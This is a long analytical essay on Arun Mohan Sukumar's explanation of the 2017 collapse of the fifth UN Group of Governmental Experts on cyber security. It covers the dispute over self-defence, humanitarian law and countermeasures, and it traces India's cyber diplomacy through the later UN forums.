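# Arun Mohan Sukumar on the 2017 Failure of the UN Cyber Expert Group and on International Cyber Norms

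## The UN expert group on cyber conflict and Sukumar's connection to it

Arun Mohan Sukumar is an Indian scholar of law and international relations who studies the rules states should follow in cyberspace. Sukumar (2017), in *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, argued that a United Nations expert group had collapsed that June over a needless dispute about international law. He wrote that its members had abandoned agreements on practical norms of behaviour that mattered more than any endorsement of legal principles.

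Sukumar wrote about the fifth UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on information and communications technologies (ICTs) in international security. The Secretary-General separately appointed each of the six groups that met between 2004 and 2021.

### How a GGE worked

A GGE began in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where states deal with disarmament and international security. The committee recommended a resolution, and the Assembly then asked the Secretary-General to study the subject with the help of a group of experts and report back. James Lewis, a researcher at a Washington think tank, worked on the 2013 and 2015 reports for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which drafted them for the groups. He writes in *Report of the International Security Cyber Issues Workshop Series* that when setting up a group, states negotiated over its mandate, size and number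 of sessions, partly with the budget in mind. By tradition, the five permanent members of the Security Council each had a seat. UN officials divided the other seats by region, and governments sometimes lobbied the Secretariat's leaders for one.

The choice of committee narrowed the agenda. Successive groups decided that espionage, internet governance, development and digital privacy were outside their remit. Espionage was a large omission. Lewis counts thousands of cases of cyber espionage and cybercrime, but perhaps a dozen in which states used cyber tools to coerce each other.

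Officially, the experts did not represent their governments, but Sukumar (2016), in *UN Reconstitutes its Top Cyber Body*, observed that states sent high-level delegations that "closely toe the official line". His examples were Andrei Krutskikh, an adviser to President Putin, and Michele Markoff of the US State Department. The membership list in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) supports his observation, since most of the experts came from foreign ministries. Pakistan's main expert worked at its military's joint staff headquarters. Ghana's expert, who sat on the board of the national communications authority, was the closest to an outsider.

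A group usually met in private for four separate weeks. It admitted no observers, not even from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and published no summaries of its meetings. It worked by consensus, so any member that did not accept the whole report could block it. The UN's length limit left only 4,000 to 5,000 words for the body of the text. Lewis's workshop participants noted that agreement in these conditions often came through "constructive ambiguity, not legalistic precision".

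If the experts agreed, the Secretary-General passed their report to the General Assembly, which normally welcomed it. In 2015 the Assembly also called on all states to be guided by the report, though its recommendations remained non-binding. If the experts disagreed, the chair submitted a bare procedural note with the members' names and the meeting dates. The UN published only such a note about the substance of the 2017 talks, so accounts of the breakdown, including Sukumar's, depend on what participants chose to disclose. Delerue's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* records that by 2018 Cuba, Russia and the United States had published their experts' explanations. China and Germany, whose diplomat Karsten Geier chaired the group, had not.

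### The UN forums from 1998 to 2026

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote that December. The first GGE followed six years later and failed. According to Lewis, its members reportedly split over how to describe the threat from military uses of ICTs, and over whether "information security" should cover content as well as the networks that carry it. The second group produced a short report in 2010 that set the agenda for later work: norms of state behaviour, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with weak defences.

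The first seven rows of the table come largely from *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

| Years | Forum | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First GGE | 15 | No consensus |
| 2009–2010 | Second GGE | 15 | Report |
| 2012–2013 | Third GGE | 15 | Report: international law applies |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE | 20 | Report: eleven cyber norms |
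| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE | 25 | No consensus |
| 2019–2021 | First Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) | All UN members | Report |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth GGE | 25 | Report |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG | All UN members | Gave way to the Global Mechanism |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All UN members | Permanent forum |

The 2017 failure split the process in two. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up a sixth GGE, after a campaign led by the United States, and the OEWG, a Russian initiative that any member state could join. The OEWG's wider membership answered a real complaint about the GGEs, since by Delerue's count only 38 of the UN's 193 members had sat on any of the first five. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, by which time the Assembly had already voted for a second OEWG.

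The Global Mechanism, its permanent successor, held an organizational session in March 2026. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the mechanism's first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegates there still debated threats, norms and international law as separate items, much as the experts had in the GGEs.

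### What the 2013 and 2015 groups agreed

The third group settled the most basic legal question in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013). Experts from fifteen states, including China, India, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applies to the use of ICTs. They also agreed that states have sovereignty over the ICT infrastructure on their territory, are responsible for wrongful acts attributable to them, and must not use proxies to commit such acts. Lewis credits the report with ending a widespread belief that the internet was a global commons beyond the reach of states.

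The 2015 group partly explained how international law applies online. It listed the UN Charter principles that bind states there as elsewhere, including the peaceful settlement of disputes, respect for human rights, and the bans on the use of force and on intervention in another state's internal affairs. It was much more guarded about the law of conflict. The experts noted "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" and said that the matter needed further study, but they did not use the term "self-defence". Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) points out that the phrase "inherent right" occurs in the Charter only in the article on self-defence. The experts also listed four principles of humanitarian law, with the qualifier "where applicable", without naming humanitarian law itself. They did not mention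 countermeasures.

Sukumar charges that the controversy of 2017 was "manufactured" because the earlier groups had already declared international law applicable. They had done so in general terms, but the 2015 group had only alluded to or left out the three subjects disputed in draft paragraph 34, the passage on which the talks broke down.

The better-known product of 2015 is a list of eleven cyber norms. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. Another is that states should not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. A third is that states should not tolerate cyber operations from their own soil that they know breach international law. The experts called all eleven norms voluntary and non-binding. They explained that norms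 set standards by which other states can judge a state's conduct, but don't forbid anything the law allows. However, the infrastructure norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so international law already requires some of what the norm recommends.

### The legal terms

Suppose malicious software sent from State A knocks out part of State B's power grid. How State B may legally respond depends on how lawyers classify the event.

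They first ask whether A has broken binding law or only a voluntary norm. A state that breaches international law commits an internationally wrongful act. It must stop the act and make good the damage, and the injured state gains certain rights of response. Breaching a voluntary norm has none of these consequences. B can protest, name A in public or expel its diplomats, but it could lawfully do all of that even if A had broken no norm.

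Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or **use of force** between states without defining it. Lewis reports an implicit understanding among many governments that a cyber operation qualifies if it causes physical destruction or casualties. His example of physical damage is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant. He thinks only three or four incidents had reached the threshold by 2016. Flooding a website with traffic does not count. States have no agreed view on operations in between, such as erasing data, disrupting a service, or shutting down a power grid for an evening without damaging anything.

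An **armed attack** triggers the right of **self-defence** under Article 51. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks, while the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can qualify. If B suffers an armed attack, it may respond with force that is necessary and proportionate. Within those limits, it may use physical as well as cyber force, such as bombing the building that the operation came from.

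Most cyber operations fall well short of that, which is why **countermeasures** matter. These are normally unlawful steps that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. B might, for instance, disable the servers in A that control the malware. B must establish which state is responsible and direct its countermeasures at that state, and it may not use force. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and end once A complies, and B should normally call on A to stop before acting. States disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures on B's behalf. Estonia has argued that it may, and France that it may not. People close to the process sometimes used the term loosely. Lewis's report on the 2016 workshops gives Security Council sanctions as an example, though those rest on the Council's own powers and not on the rights of an injured state.

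**International humanitarian law** governs how armed conflict is fought, whoever started it, and does not apply in peacetime. If A and B were at war, it would require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians, so attacking a grid that also powers hospitals would raise difficulties. Specialists still dispute how some of its rules apply to cyber operations, for example whether deleting civilian data counts as attacking a civilian object.

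Finally, a criminal gang on A's territory may have sent the malware without any involvement by A's government. **Due diligence** is a state's responsibility not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm others. The fullest statement of it is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook on cyber operations that a group of legal scholars wrote with the support of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. According to Just Security's summary, the manual applies the duty only when an operation is still going on and seriously affects another state's legal rights, and the territorial state knows about it and could feasibly stop it. Brazil, France, Germany and several others regard due diligence as binding law. Israel and Argentina deny that any such rule exists for cyberspace, and the GGEs wrote it down as a norm. If due diligence is law, A's failure to act against the gang is itself a wrongful act,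 and B may take countermeasures that it could not take if due diligence were only a norm.

### Sukumar's posts and his access to the talks

Sukumar studied law at NALSAR University of Law in India and took his master's degree and doctorate at the Fletcher School of Tufts University, according to Ashoka University's *Arun Sukumar*. He has also worked as an assistant editor at the newspaper *The Hindu*. In 2015 he was writing from National Law University Delhi, where he was a senior fellow. By June 2016 he headed the Cyber Initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, and he was still there in 2017. He later went to Leiden University, first as a postdoctoral fellow in its Hague Program on International Cyber Security, which the Dutch foreign ministry funded, and then as an assistant professor. He is now an assistant professor at Ashoka University in India. (The byline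 on his July 2017 article gives the Ashoka post, which he did not yet hold when he wrote it.)

It is harder to establish how much he saw from inside the group. *Arun Sukumar heads ORF's Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative* (2017), a profile that a blog reposted that April, says he "served as an independent legal expert to the UN GGE" at UNIDIR's invitation. Read literally, that would put him in the negotiating room, which the rules limited to the experts, their advisers and UN staff.

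The records better support a more modest reading of the profile. UNIDIR's *List of Participants* (2016) names him among 17 non-governmental experts at a workshop on international law in Geneva from 19 to 21 April 2016, four months before the fifth group first met. The profile probably meant this workshop, one of three that UNIDIR and Lewis's think tank held to prepare for the group's work. It still gave him good access, since nine former GGE experts attended, including Krutskikh, Markoff and Geier, as did officials from Cuba, China and India. According to Lewis, the workshop's central conclusion was that discussion of how the law applies had not advanced far enough for meaningful progress in negotiations. Sukumar made a similar point a year later when he complained that the GGE had "put the cart before the horse" by asking states to affirm legal principles before anyone had worked out the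 details.

The profile also describes him as the non-governmental member of India's official delegation to the consultations on the *Tallinn Manual*. The Dutch foreign ministry and the NATO-affiliated centre ran these consultations so that governments could comment on drafts, as CCDCOE's *Over 50 States Consult Tallinn Manual 2.0* explains. The Strategist's *Tallinn 2.0* lists India among the active participants at a meeting in The Hague. Neither account names India's delegates, so the profile is the only evidence that he took part.

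The Netherlands helped pay for the Geneva workshops, ran the Tallinn consultations, funded the Leiden programme, and had a seat in the 2016–2017 group. These Dutch ties are worth keeping in mind, although the 2017 article sharply criticises both camps.

Sukumar was a well-connected outsider during the fifth group's last days. He quotes a phrase from draft paragraph 34 and describes how earlier drafts differed, so somebody had evidently shown him the text or told him what was in it. He also says that two unnamed negotiators confirmed the list of norms the group had agreed before it broke up.

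## Why the 2017 talks failed, according to Sukumar

The fifth GGE held its last session in New York from 19 to 23 June 2017, according to the United Nations procedural report. In an article published eleven days later, Sukumar blamed both camps. Some states had rejected draft paragraph 34 because they said it would militarise cyberspace, a reason he called "untenable" and "facetious". Others had "doggedly" insisted on a right to take countermeasures, which he thought could encourage destabilising conduct.

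The dispute concerned self-defence, international humanitarian law and countermeasures. For each, Sukumar sets aside the legal argument and looks for a military interest behind it. The draft he describes may not have been the last. James Lewis reports in The Cipher Brief, an online security publication, that the chair kept the talks open after the final session and circulated a revised text in July.

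### Self-defence

Cuba made the fullest public objection. Its expert complained that the draft treated malicious use of ICTs as equivalent to an "armed attack" in order to justify "the alleged applicability in this context of the right to self-defense". The expert said this would result in a "Law of the Jungle" in which powerful states always prevailed over vulnerable ones. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019) quotes the statement.

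Sukumar thinks the real concern was military. A state that would lose a conventional war can still do serious harm with cyber operations, but it keeps that advantage only while its stronger opponent hesitates to respond with armed force.

In the power grid example, State A's malware burns out transformers across State B, hospitals lose electricity and patients die. This would probably count as an armed attack, so B could respond in self-defence, even with air strikes. If A's military is much weaker, it would then face the kind of fight it used malware to avoid. B could cite a UN report confirming its right to self-defence when justifying the strikes to its allies and the Security Council, although the report would not create that right. A would therefore have more reason to believe B's threat of force before attacking. Sukumar argues that confirming the right "serves as a deterrent against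 conventionally inferior adversaries". He suggests that Russia feared such retaliation from the United States, while India might welcome the wording for use against Pakistan.

The example is plausible. In June 2017, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that investigators suspected Russian hackers of causing blackouts in Kiev in 2015 and 2016 (Segal, in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock*).

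Sukumar offers little evidence for the motive he describes. After quoting Cuba, he introduces his own explanation with "In reality" and cites no official or document to support it. He is careful to say only that Russia "may be concerned". Lewis, who also says that Russia and China feared the United States would use the text to justify retaliation, gives somewhat more evidence. He traces the fear to the American-led interventions in Serbia in the 1990s and Iraq in 2003, and reports that a Chinese negotiator remarked in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence.

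The Russian evidence is mixed. CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?* reports that Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's expert, explained after the talks that the use of force is inadmissible online and offline, and that states need reliable ways to attribute attacks before they adopt permissive rules on self-defence. Yet Krutskikh had earlier proposed drawing "an equation mark between cyber attacks and armed attacks". A government worried mainly about American military force would be unlikely to want cyber attacks treated as armed attacks unless it expected to be the victim.

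The motive fits Cuba even less well. Sukumar points to no Cuban cyber force whose advantage the paragraph would have removed. Fear of retaliation, which he presents as the hidden reason, was largely the country's public one. Cuba's statement objected to military action by states "claiming to be victims" of unlawful cyber operations.

He also unintentionally supports Cuba's argument. He writes that it is the "sovereign prerogative of states to define what qualifies" as an armed attack. Many lawyers would disagree, because a state that misjudges the threshold and responds with force is itself breaking the law. But if powerful states decide for themselves in practice, a small state has good reason to worry about a text that confirms the right to self-defence without defining the threshold.

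### International humanitarian law

China had long argued that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace would legitimise military activity there. Cuba made the same point in its statement, saying that this step would "legitimize a scenario of war" in cyberspace.

The standard legal answer is that humanitarian law limits how states fight and has no bearing on whether they may go to war. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, give this answer in Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). The International Committee of the Red Cross took the same view that November. Henriksen records that it told the UN it was "in no way condoning cyber warfare" by asserting that the law applies.

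In Sukumar's view, countries that were quickly building up offensive cyber forces wanted time to test new weapons on civilian networks and critical infrastructure. Committing to humanitarian law might rule out weapons whose effects they could not yet control.

Suppose A and B are already at war, and B wants to answer the attack on its grid by disabling A's military command network. Humanitarian law allows B to attack that network, but the malware may have to cross civilian systems to reach it. If B cannot direct the malware at the military target or limit its spread, the attack may be unlawful. A well-resourced cyber power has the intelligence and engineering needed for that precision. A newcomer has cruder tools, and the rule might prohibit most of them. Sukumar therefore doubts that many aspiring "cyber powers" will accept the rule until someone works out what the duty to distinguish between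 military and civilian targets requires.

This is the most speculative part of his argument. Humanitarian law would not stop a state from testing malware in a foreign power station in peacetime, though other rules might. It does affect weapons development, because a treaty, Additional Protocol I, requires its parties to review new weapons for compliance. But Schmitt and Vihul point out that China, Russia and Cuba are parties, so blocking a sentence in a GGE report would not have freed them from that duty.

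Sukumar cites no evidence that any government objected in order to protect its testing. The closest support is Lewis's claim in The Cipher Brief that Chinese officials privately admitted they were reluctant to commit to how the law applies because their capabilities still lagged behind America's. That is also a reason to delay, but it is broader than the one Sukumar gives. Henriksen also detects "fence sitting" in China's approach, but he infers it from China's public positions.

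The objection may also have been more sincere than Sukumar allows. Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen advised the Estonian and Finnish experts in the fifth group, so they were much closer to the talks than he was. In *Parabasis*, Tikk and Kerttunen (2018) explain that China and Russia read the Charter's ban on force as absolute for ICTs. On that reading, states must never use these technologies as weapons, and rules for using them in war would wrongly suggest that they may. Tikk and Kerttunen call China's position "strictly textualist, political and principled at the same time". They find the Western reading principled too, but "tainted by the evident operational interests" of the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

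Cuba had made a similar argument before the final session. In a submission dated 5 April 2017, which the United Nations (2017) published with other national views, it called cooperation between all states the only way to keep cyberspace from becoming a "theatre of military operations". Three years later, the Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN (2020) was still complaining, and described "full and unconditional" application of international law, including humanitarian law, as a pretext. Cuba again called for a ban on the militarisation of cyberspace in February 2025, according to Prensa Latina's *Cuba rejects use of ICTs as a pretext for war* (2025). This repetition doesn't prove that these states were sincere, since they could also repeat an argument because it was useful, but it is evidence against the idea that they improvised an excuse in June 2017.

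The objecting states' legal claim is still weak, but it has some merit because humanitarian law permits some things as well as forbidding others. Schmitt and Vihul warn these states that without humanitarian law, they would have to follow the stricter rules of human rights law during armed conflicts. A weak state that expects to be attacked might well prefer stricter rules for everyone.

### Countermeasures

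If A's malware switches off B's grid for one evening and damages nothing, few lawyers would call this an armed attack, so B may not respond with military force. B may still take countermeasures until A stops if the outage was an internationally wrongful act by A. It could disable the servers that control the malware, or withhold a payment that it owes A under a treaty.

Every state has this right on paper, but weaker states may be unable to use it. If B is the weaker state, it may be unable to trace the malware or get into A's servers. Even if it could do both, weak states can rarely push strong ones into compliance by breaking obligations of their own, according to a second article in The Cipher Brief. If A is the weaker state, it may find its servers disabled on B's word alone. Schmitt and Vihul reply that the law already guards against this, because a state that takes countermeasures against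 the wrong country acts unlawfully, even if its mistake was reasonable. This safeguard helps A less if it lacks the technical means to show that B was mistaken.

Sukumar says the United States pressed for the right because it had a clear advantage in offensive cyber capabilities. Other states worried about rash responses and did not want militarily advanced countries to frame the rules.

His evidence is better here, because he knew something about the drafting. Paragraph 34 referred generally to a right "to respond to internationally wrongful acts" that states commit with ICTs. He reports that the drafters had earlier tried "rather painstakingly" to include scenarios that could trigger countermeasures. A list might have limited the right to agreed cases, whereas the general phrase leaves more to the injured state's judgement. He does not say who wanted the scenarios or who removed them. Those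 details would have revealed more about motives than anything else in the article.

Tikk and Kerttunen add a reason that Sukumar misses. The usual limits on countermeasures come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. States have never turned those articles into a treaty. Tikk and Kerttunen write that some governments were hesitant about countermeasures being used by countries that had disputed whether the limits bind everyone. A strong state might have welcomed the right in paragraph 34 while still disputing the limits on it.

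Sukumar confuses matters by describing the American demand as one for a "right to cyber reprisal". Lawyers today mostly use "reprisal" for forcible retaliation, which the UN Charter forbids in peacetime, or for certain otherwise unlawful acts in war. Countermeasures, by contrast, exclude force and aim to make a state comply, not to punish it. Cuba blurred the same distinction when it accused other states of seeking to legitimise "unilateral punitive force actions". By speaking of reprisal, Sukumar accepts much of Cuba's description of the American position, although he dismisses its broader complaint about militarisation.

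Sukumar was not alone in this mistake. Lewis calls countermeasures "retaliatory acts", and Segal had to correct his post after lawyers told him that he had wrongly placed countermeasures under the law of self-defence. But the mistake affects Sukumar's argument, because he blames the United States for demanding something that "risks opening the door further for destabilizing conduct". That risk is real if states would treat the right to take countermeasures as permission to retaliate, but smaller if they would keep to the legal limits, which he does not discuss.

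### Who refused what

The American expert, Michele Markoff, took the opposite view of what was destabilising. In her statement of 23 June, *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, Markoff (2017) said she had sought "clear and direct statements" on all three subjects, so that states would know how others may and may not respond to cyber incidents. Silence about lawful responses would fail to deter attackers and would leave other states without the reassurance that the law constrains a victim's response.

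Markoff also complained that the final draft "insufficiently addresses these issues", and said that releasing a report without a clear position on them would send a "troubling and potentially destabilizing signal". The United States was therefore unwilling to accept the draft as it stood. Sukumar attributes the refusal to endorse paragraph 34 to the states that talked of militarisation, and Schmitt and Vihul likewise blame Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China. Yet on the day the session ended, Cuba objected that the text went too far, while the United States objected that it did not go far enough. The vague phrase about a right to respond could easily have displeased both.

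Markoff and Sukumar agree that the objecting states wanted freedom of action, but Markoff's accusation is much broader. She concluded that they believed themselves free to pursue political ends in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". That is hard to reconcile with what two of them, Cuba and Russia, published. Delerue notes that both rejected the three disputed subjects but reaffirmed that international law applies to cyberspace. Sukumar's suggestion that the objecting states were protecting particular military options fits the record better.

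Schmitt and Vihul's view of the law is the closest to Sukumar's. They call the disputed points "legal soft-balls" and the objections "essentially political arguments that make little legal sense". They have a stake in this position, since their manual rests on the view that existing law already covers cyber operations. They don't share his criticism of the American side, and they are more tentative about motives. They admit that it is "unclear" why the objectors acted this way, and suggest that these states may have resented Western rule-making, wanted to deny the West a legal justification for responding to their operations, or been reacting to bad relations elsewhere. The second suggestion is close to Sukumar's account of Russia.

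Lewis shares Sukumar's impatience with both camps. He calls the Russian and Chinese objections to self-defence "frivolous", but thinks the GGE had no need to endorse the right again, because Article 51 binds its members anyway. The two differ over what went wrong in the drafting. Lewis thinks a "desire for a detailed agreement" on how the law applies made the talks fail. Western democracies wanted explicit language and smaller countries wanted a more precise and logical text, but "precision is the enemy of agreement in international negotiations". Sukumar faults the group for seeking endorsement of legal principles "without detailing them or understanding their consequences for military strategies", but he also calls it a strategic mistake to spend so much political capital on explaining how the law applies. He probably meant that states should work out the military consequences first and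 seek endorsement later, but the article never quite says so.

Neither man mentions that the General Assembly had told the group to study how international law applies. Markoff relied on this mandate, which weakens any suggestion that the experts could have left the subject alone.

Tikk and Kerttunen doubt that the talks had any "single decisive point of failure". The group had grown to 25 members, which made discussions repetitive and harder to manage, and it met soon after the previous group had finished. The Western states also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether due diligence is binding law. But the two advisers agree with Sukumar that because the group gave priority to international law, disagreement over it left the other sections of the report "held hostage".

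### Whether the controversy was "manufactured"

Sukumar calls the controversy manufactured, partly because of what the 2013 and 2015 groups had already accepted. He adds that it did not "seem to be any country's position" that states have no right of self-defence against a cyber operation grave enough to be an armed attack.

The second reason looks wrong. Cuba explicitly disputed the "alleged applicability" of self-defence. Tikk and Kerttunen say China and Russia read the ban on force as absolute, which would not obviously allow self-defence either. Sukumar may be right that these positions are legally unsound, but governments did hold them.

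A more modest version of the claim is still defensible. States with opposed military interests may have made legal arguments about questions that the law had mostly answered. Sukumar could then consistently say that the legal controversy was artificial but that real conflicts of interest lay behind it.

Sukumar's conclusion that the fight was also needless is hard to reconcile with his account of the states' motives. The fight was needless only if the disputed sentences mattered little to those states, but on his account the sentences would deter weaker adversaries, rule out some new weapons and help the strongest cyber power to hit back. If he is right about the motives, both camps had serious reasons to hold out. He can still argue that they weighed those reasons badly against the norms they lost, but that is a criticism of their priorities, and the word "manufactured" suggests something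 else.

There was also no obvious compromise. The group could have repeated the cautious language of 2015 and kept the rest of its report, but Markoff's statement suggests that the United States would have refused.

Sukumar's explanation depends on motives that outsiders could only infer. He mentions two negotiators who confirmed the agreed norms, but he doesn't attribute his explanation of why states objected to either of them. Several other commentators also suspected that Russia or China feared American retaliation, but they worked largely from the same few public statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even Lewis, who had better contacts than most, was not one of the 2017 group's consultants. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, who had advised every GGE except the first, warned at a UNIDIR conference in New York in October 2017 that outsiders had to "fill in the blanks"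 about a process without records, and that several inaccuracies had become accepted as fact (Mueller 2017, *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*).

Sukumar spoke on the next panel and stated his diagnosis more clearly. He said the disagreement about law might never have arisen if states had first discussed what cyber weapons meant for strategic stability. He also showed more sympathy for the weaker side. In July he had stressed that cyber operations give an advantage to states with inferior conventional forces. In October, by Mueller's account, he stressed that cyber operations give strong states a new way to coerce small ones, and that smaller and emerging states feared being left out of a legal debate dominated by the great powers. The July argument fits Russia, which has formidable hackers and reason to fear American conventional forces, but the October argument fits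 Cuba much better.

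## India, China, Russia and other non-Western states in his account

Sukumar was guessing about his own government when he suggested in 2017 that India might welcome an explicit right of self-defence. In the two years before, he had advised it more directly, urging it first to lead negotiations on a cyber treaty and then to avoid rules that would restrict its freedom to build cyber capabilities. India has mostly kept that freedom, partly by saying very little about the law.

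### Sukumar's advice to India

In *Stepping up to cyberspace*, an article for *The Hindu*, Sukumar (2015) proposed that New Delhi host a conference to replace the *Tallinn Manual* with a binding treaty on cyber warfare. He complained that the manual "merely superimposes principles of international law onto cyberspace". The manual, written by Westerners, classed hacking into a database to gather information as espionage rather than an attack, although the damage could be irreversible. He also wanted an international court that could try states as well as criminals for cross-border cybercrime, and a data protection treaty to help governments get information from multinational companies with no servers in their territory.

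The plan was ambitious for a country that, as he admitted, might lack "technological firepower". He did not explain how India would win American support for a treaty when Russia had failed to do so since 1998. He also endorsed India's official view of the internet as a "global commons" like the high seas, although India's expert had agreed in the 2013 GGE that states have sovereignty over the ICT infrastructure on their territory. He wanted a treaty partly because, he argued, governments took countermeasures in secret as they were not sure what a proportionate response to a cyber attack was. Markoff gave a similar reason in 2017 for wanting the law spelled out, but by then Sukumar thought that trying to do so was a strategic mistake.

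A year later, Sukumar no longer recommended the treaty. In *The Wire*, an Indian news site, he advised India to seek "non-intrusive regimes" that would leave governments free to develop their own cyber capabilities. He said India should support norms that make cyberspace more stable but resist controls on technology transfers. The 2015 GGE report, which he called "path-breaking", had come out in the meantime, and India had endorsed its norms in a joint fact sheet with the United States.

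India did not help write that report, and Sukumar gives two explanations for its absence from the group. Officials blamed geographical rotation, under which India gave up its seat to Pakistan. Diplomats from the group suggested that India's views on internet governance had counted against it, and cited its refusal to sign the outcome document of NetMundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil. India Foundation's *Prospects for Effective International Cooperation on Cyber Security* (2017) partly supports the diplomats. India had sat in the first three groups, so rotation had not kept it out before, and the article mentions "alleged pressures from other countries" to apply the rule. Neither account names those responsible. Sukumar attributes India's return in 2016 to better diplomacy, but the group also had more seats by then.

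Sukumar's 2016 advice is in tension with his 2017 article. In the article, he accused countries that were quickly building up cyber forces of avoiding humanitarian law to gain time for testing weapons. A year earlier, he had recommended something similar to India, asking for rules that would leave it room to build cyber capabilities.

His guess about self-defence also considers only Pakistan. By his reasoning, confirming the right to self-defence helps whichever side has the stronger conventional forces. India is stronger than Pakistan but weaker than China, so China could cite the same sentence against India. Devanny and Laudrain (2025), in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, find that Indian strategy has increasingly turned from Pakistan to China. They judge that the Indian armed forces' cyber capacity is probably equal or superior to Pakistan's and inferior to China's. India would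 probably gain less from the wording now than it would have in 2017.

### What India has said and done

India accepts that international law applies to cyberspace but has been reluctant to explain how. Devanny and Laudrain quote a 2016 speech by Arvind Gupta, then the deputy national security adviser, who said there was growing recognition that the UN Charter applies. Gupta added that debate was "inconclusive" on whether cyber intervention in other countries' networks is justified. Nearly eight years later, Basu (2024), in *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, wrote that India had still avoided a detailed statement of the kind that several other states had made. (Arindrajit Basu was a doctoral student at Leiden when Sukumar taught there, and the two wrote a paper together that year, so they are not independent witnesses.)

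India therefore had no published national position in January 2024. It may have issued one since, but Devanny and Laudrain cite none in their March 2025 survey. In July 2026 the European Union told the Global Mechanism that over 100 states had published positions, alone or collectively, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Most of these states share the common positions of the EU or the African Union, and India belongs to neither. At the same meeting Switzerland spoke for 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, and asked the forum to discuss humanitarian law and self-defence under Article 51. India did not join that statement or a similar one that Australia read for 17 states. A government eager to have the right of self-defence affirmed could easily have signed the Swiss text.

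India's votes are just as hard to classify. Basu reports that India has supported contradictory Russian and American resolutions on both the format of the talks and their basic principles. It acknowledges both camps' views in its submissions. It only repeats language on sovereignty that other states have already accepted, although "data sovereignty" is a prominent theme in its domestic politics.

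India's interventions in the OEWG fit Sukumar's expectations even less well. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project on cyber diplomacy, records India's argument that voluntary norms do not necessarily make states' behaviour more predictable. Sukumar's case for putting norms before law assumes that they help make it more predictable. India also joined Cuba, Iran and Nigeria in proposing a new norm against weaponising ICTs and using them offensively. The proposal aligned India with Cuba, the loudest critic of militarisation in 2017, while India's own armed forces were developing offensive cyber capabilities. In theory, India could still want such a ban and reserve the right to answer a Pakistani cyber attack with air strikes.

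In October 2020, in a case resembling the power grid example, Mumbai suffered a large power cut during India's border dispute with China. The security company Recorded Future later reported that malware linked to a suspected Chinese state group had been in India's electricity network at the time. The company could not show that the malware had caused the outage, and an Indian government inquiry pointed to equipment failure. Devanny and Laudrain observe that India has been far more guarded in public about such intrusions than the United States. A government that wanted to deter attacks by asserting its right to respond would have reason to name the attacker, but India may have found it safer to keep quiet about a stronger neighbour.

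India has acted more in line with the 2016 advice. It has stayed out of two initiatives, one American and one British and French, to agree on responsible use of commercial spyware. Devanny and Laudrain attribute this partly to India's wish to decide for itself when and how to use such tools, and note that staying out also protects its large domestic spyware industry.

India has been much more active on practical help. In 2022 it proposed a UN portal where countries could find security guidance, training courses and a discussion forum. In *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, an analysis from an Indian defence think tank, Samuel (2025) reports fears that the portal would need vast resources. On 24 July 2026 India's ambassador told the Global Mechanism that India would pay for all of it (CADE, *India to fund UN portal to strengthen global ICT security capacity-building*, 2026). The ambassador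 also called for capacity-building to be politically neutral, which suits India because it avoids choosing between the camps.

Basu attributes the pattern to what India expects to gain. Non-binding norms are unlikely to restrain India's adversaries, so it prefers joint exercises, bilateral agreements and small coalitions such as the Quad, its partnership with Australia, Japan and the United States. His best evidence is that India argues its positions forcefully at the World Trade Organization, where decisions are binding and affect Indian businesses.

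### Why Russia and China joined a non-binding process

In his later work, Sukumar compares states more systematically. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024), in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, sort the influential states into three groups:

- **Like-minded states**, led by the United States and European countries, have traditionally rejected treaties. They want to protect the internet as infrastructure, and in the early years the United States also wanted to keep its freedom to develop offensive capabilities.
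- **Other-minded states**, led by Russia and China, want a binding treaty negotiated at the UN, mainly to constrain the United States and its allies. They speak of "information security", which includes control over content.
- **Swing states** such as India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia align with neither camp, and both camps court them.

The United States had an obvious reason to prefer the GGEs, which could issue only non-binding reports. Russia and China wanted constraints on American power, so it is less clear why they took part.

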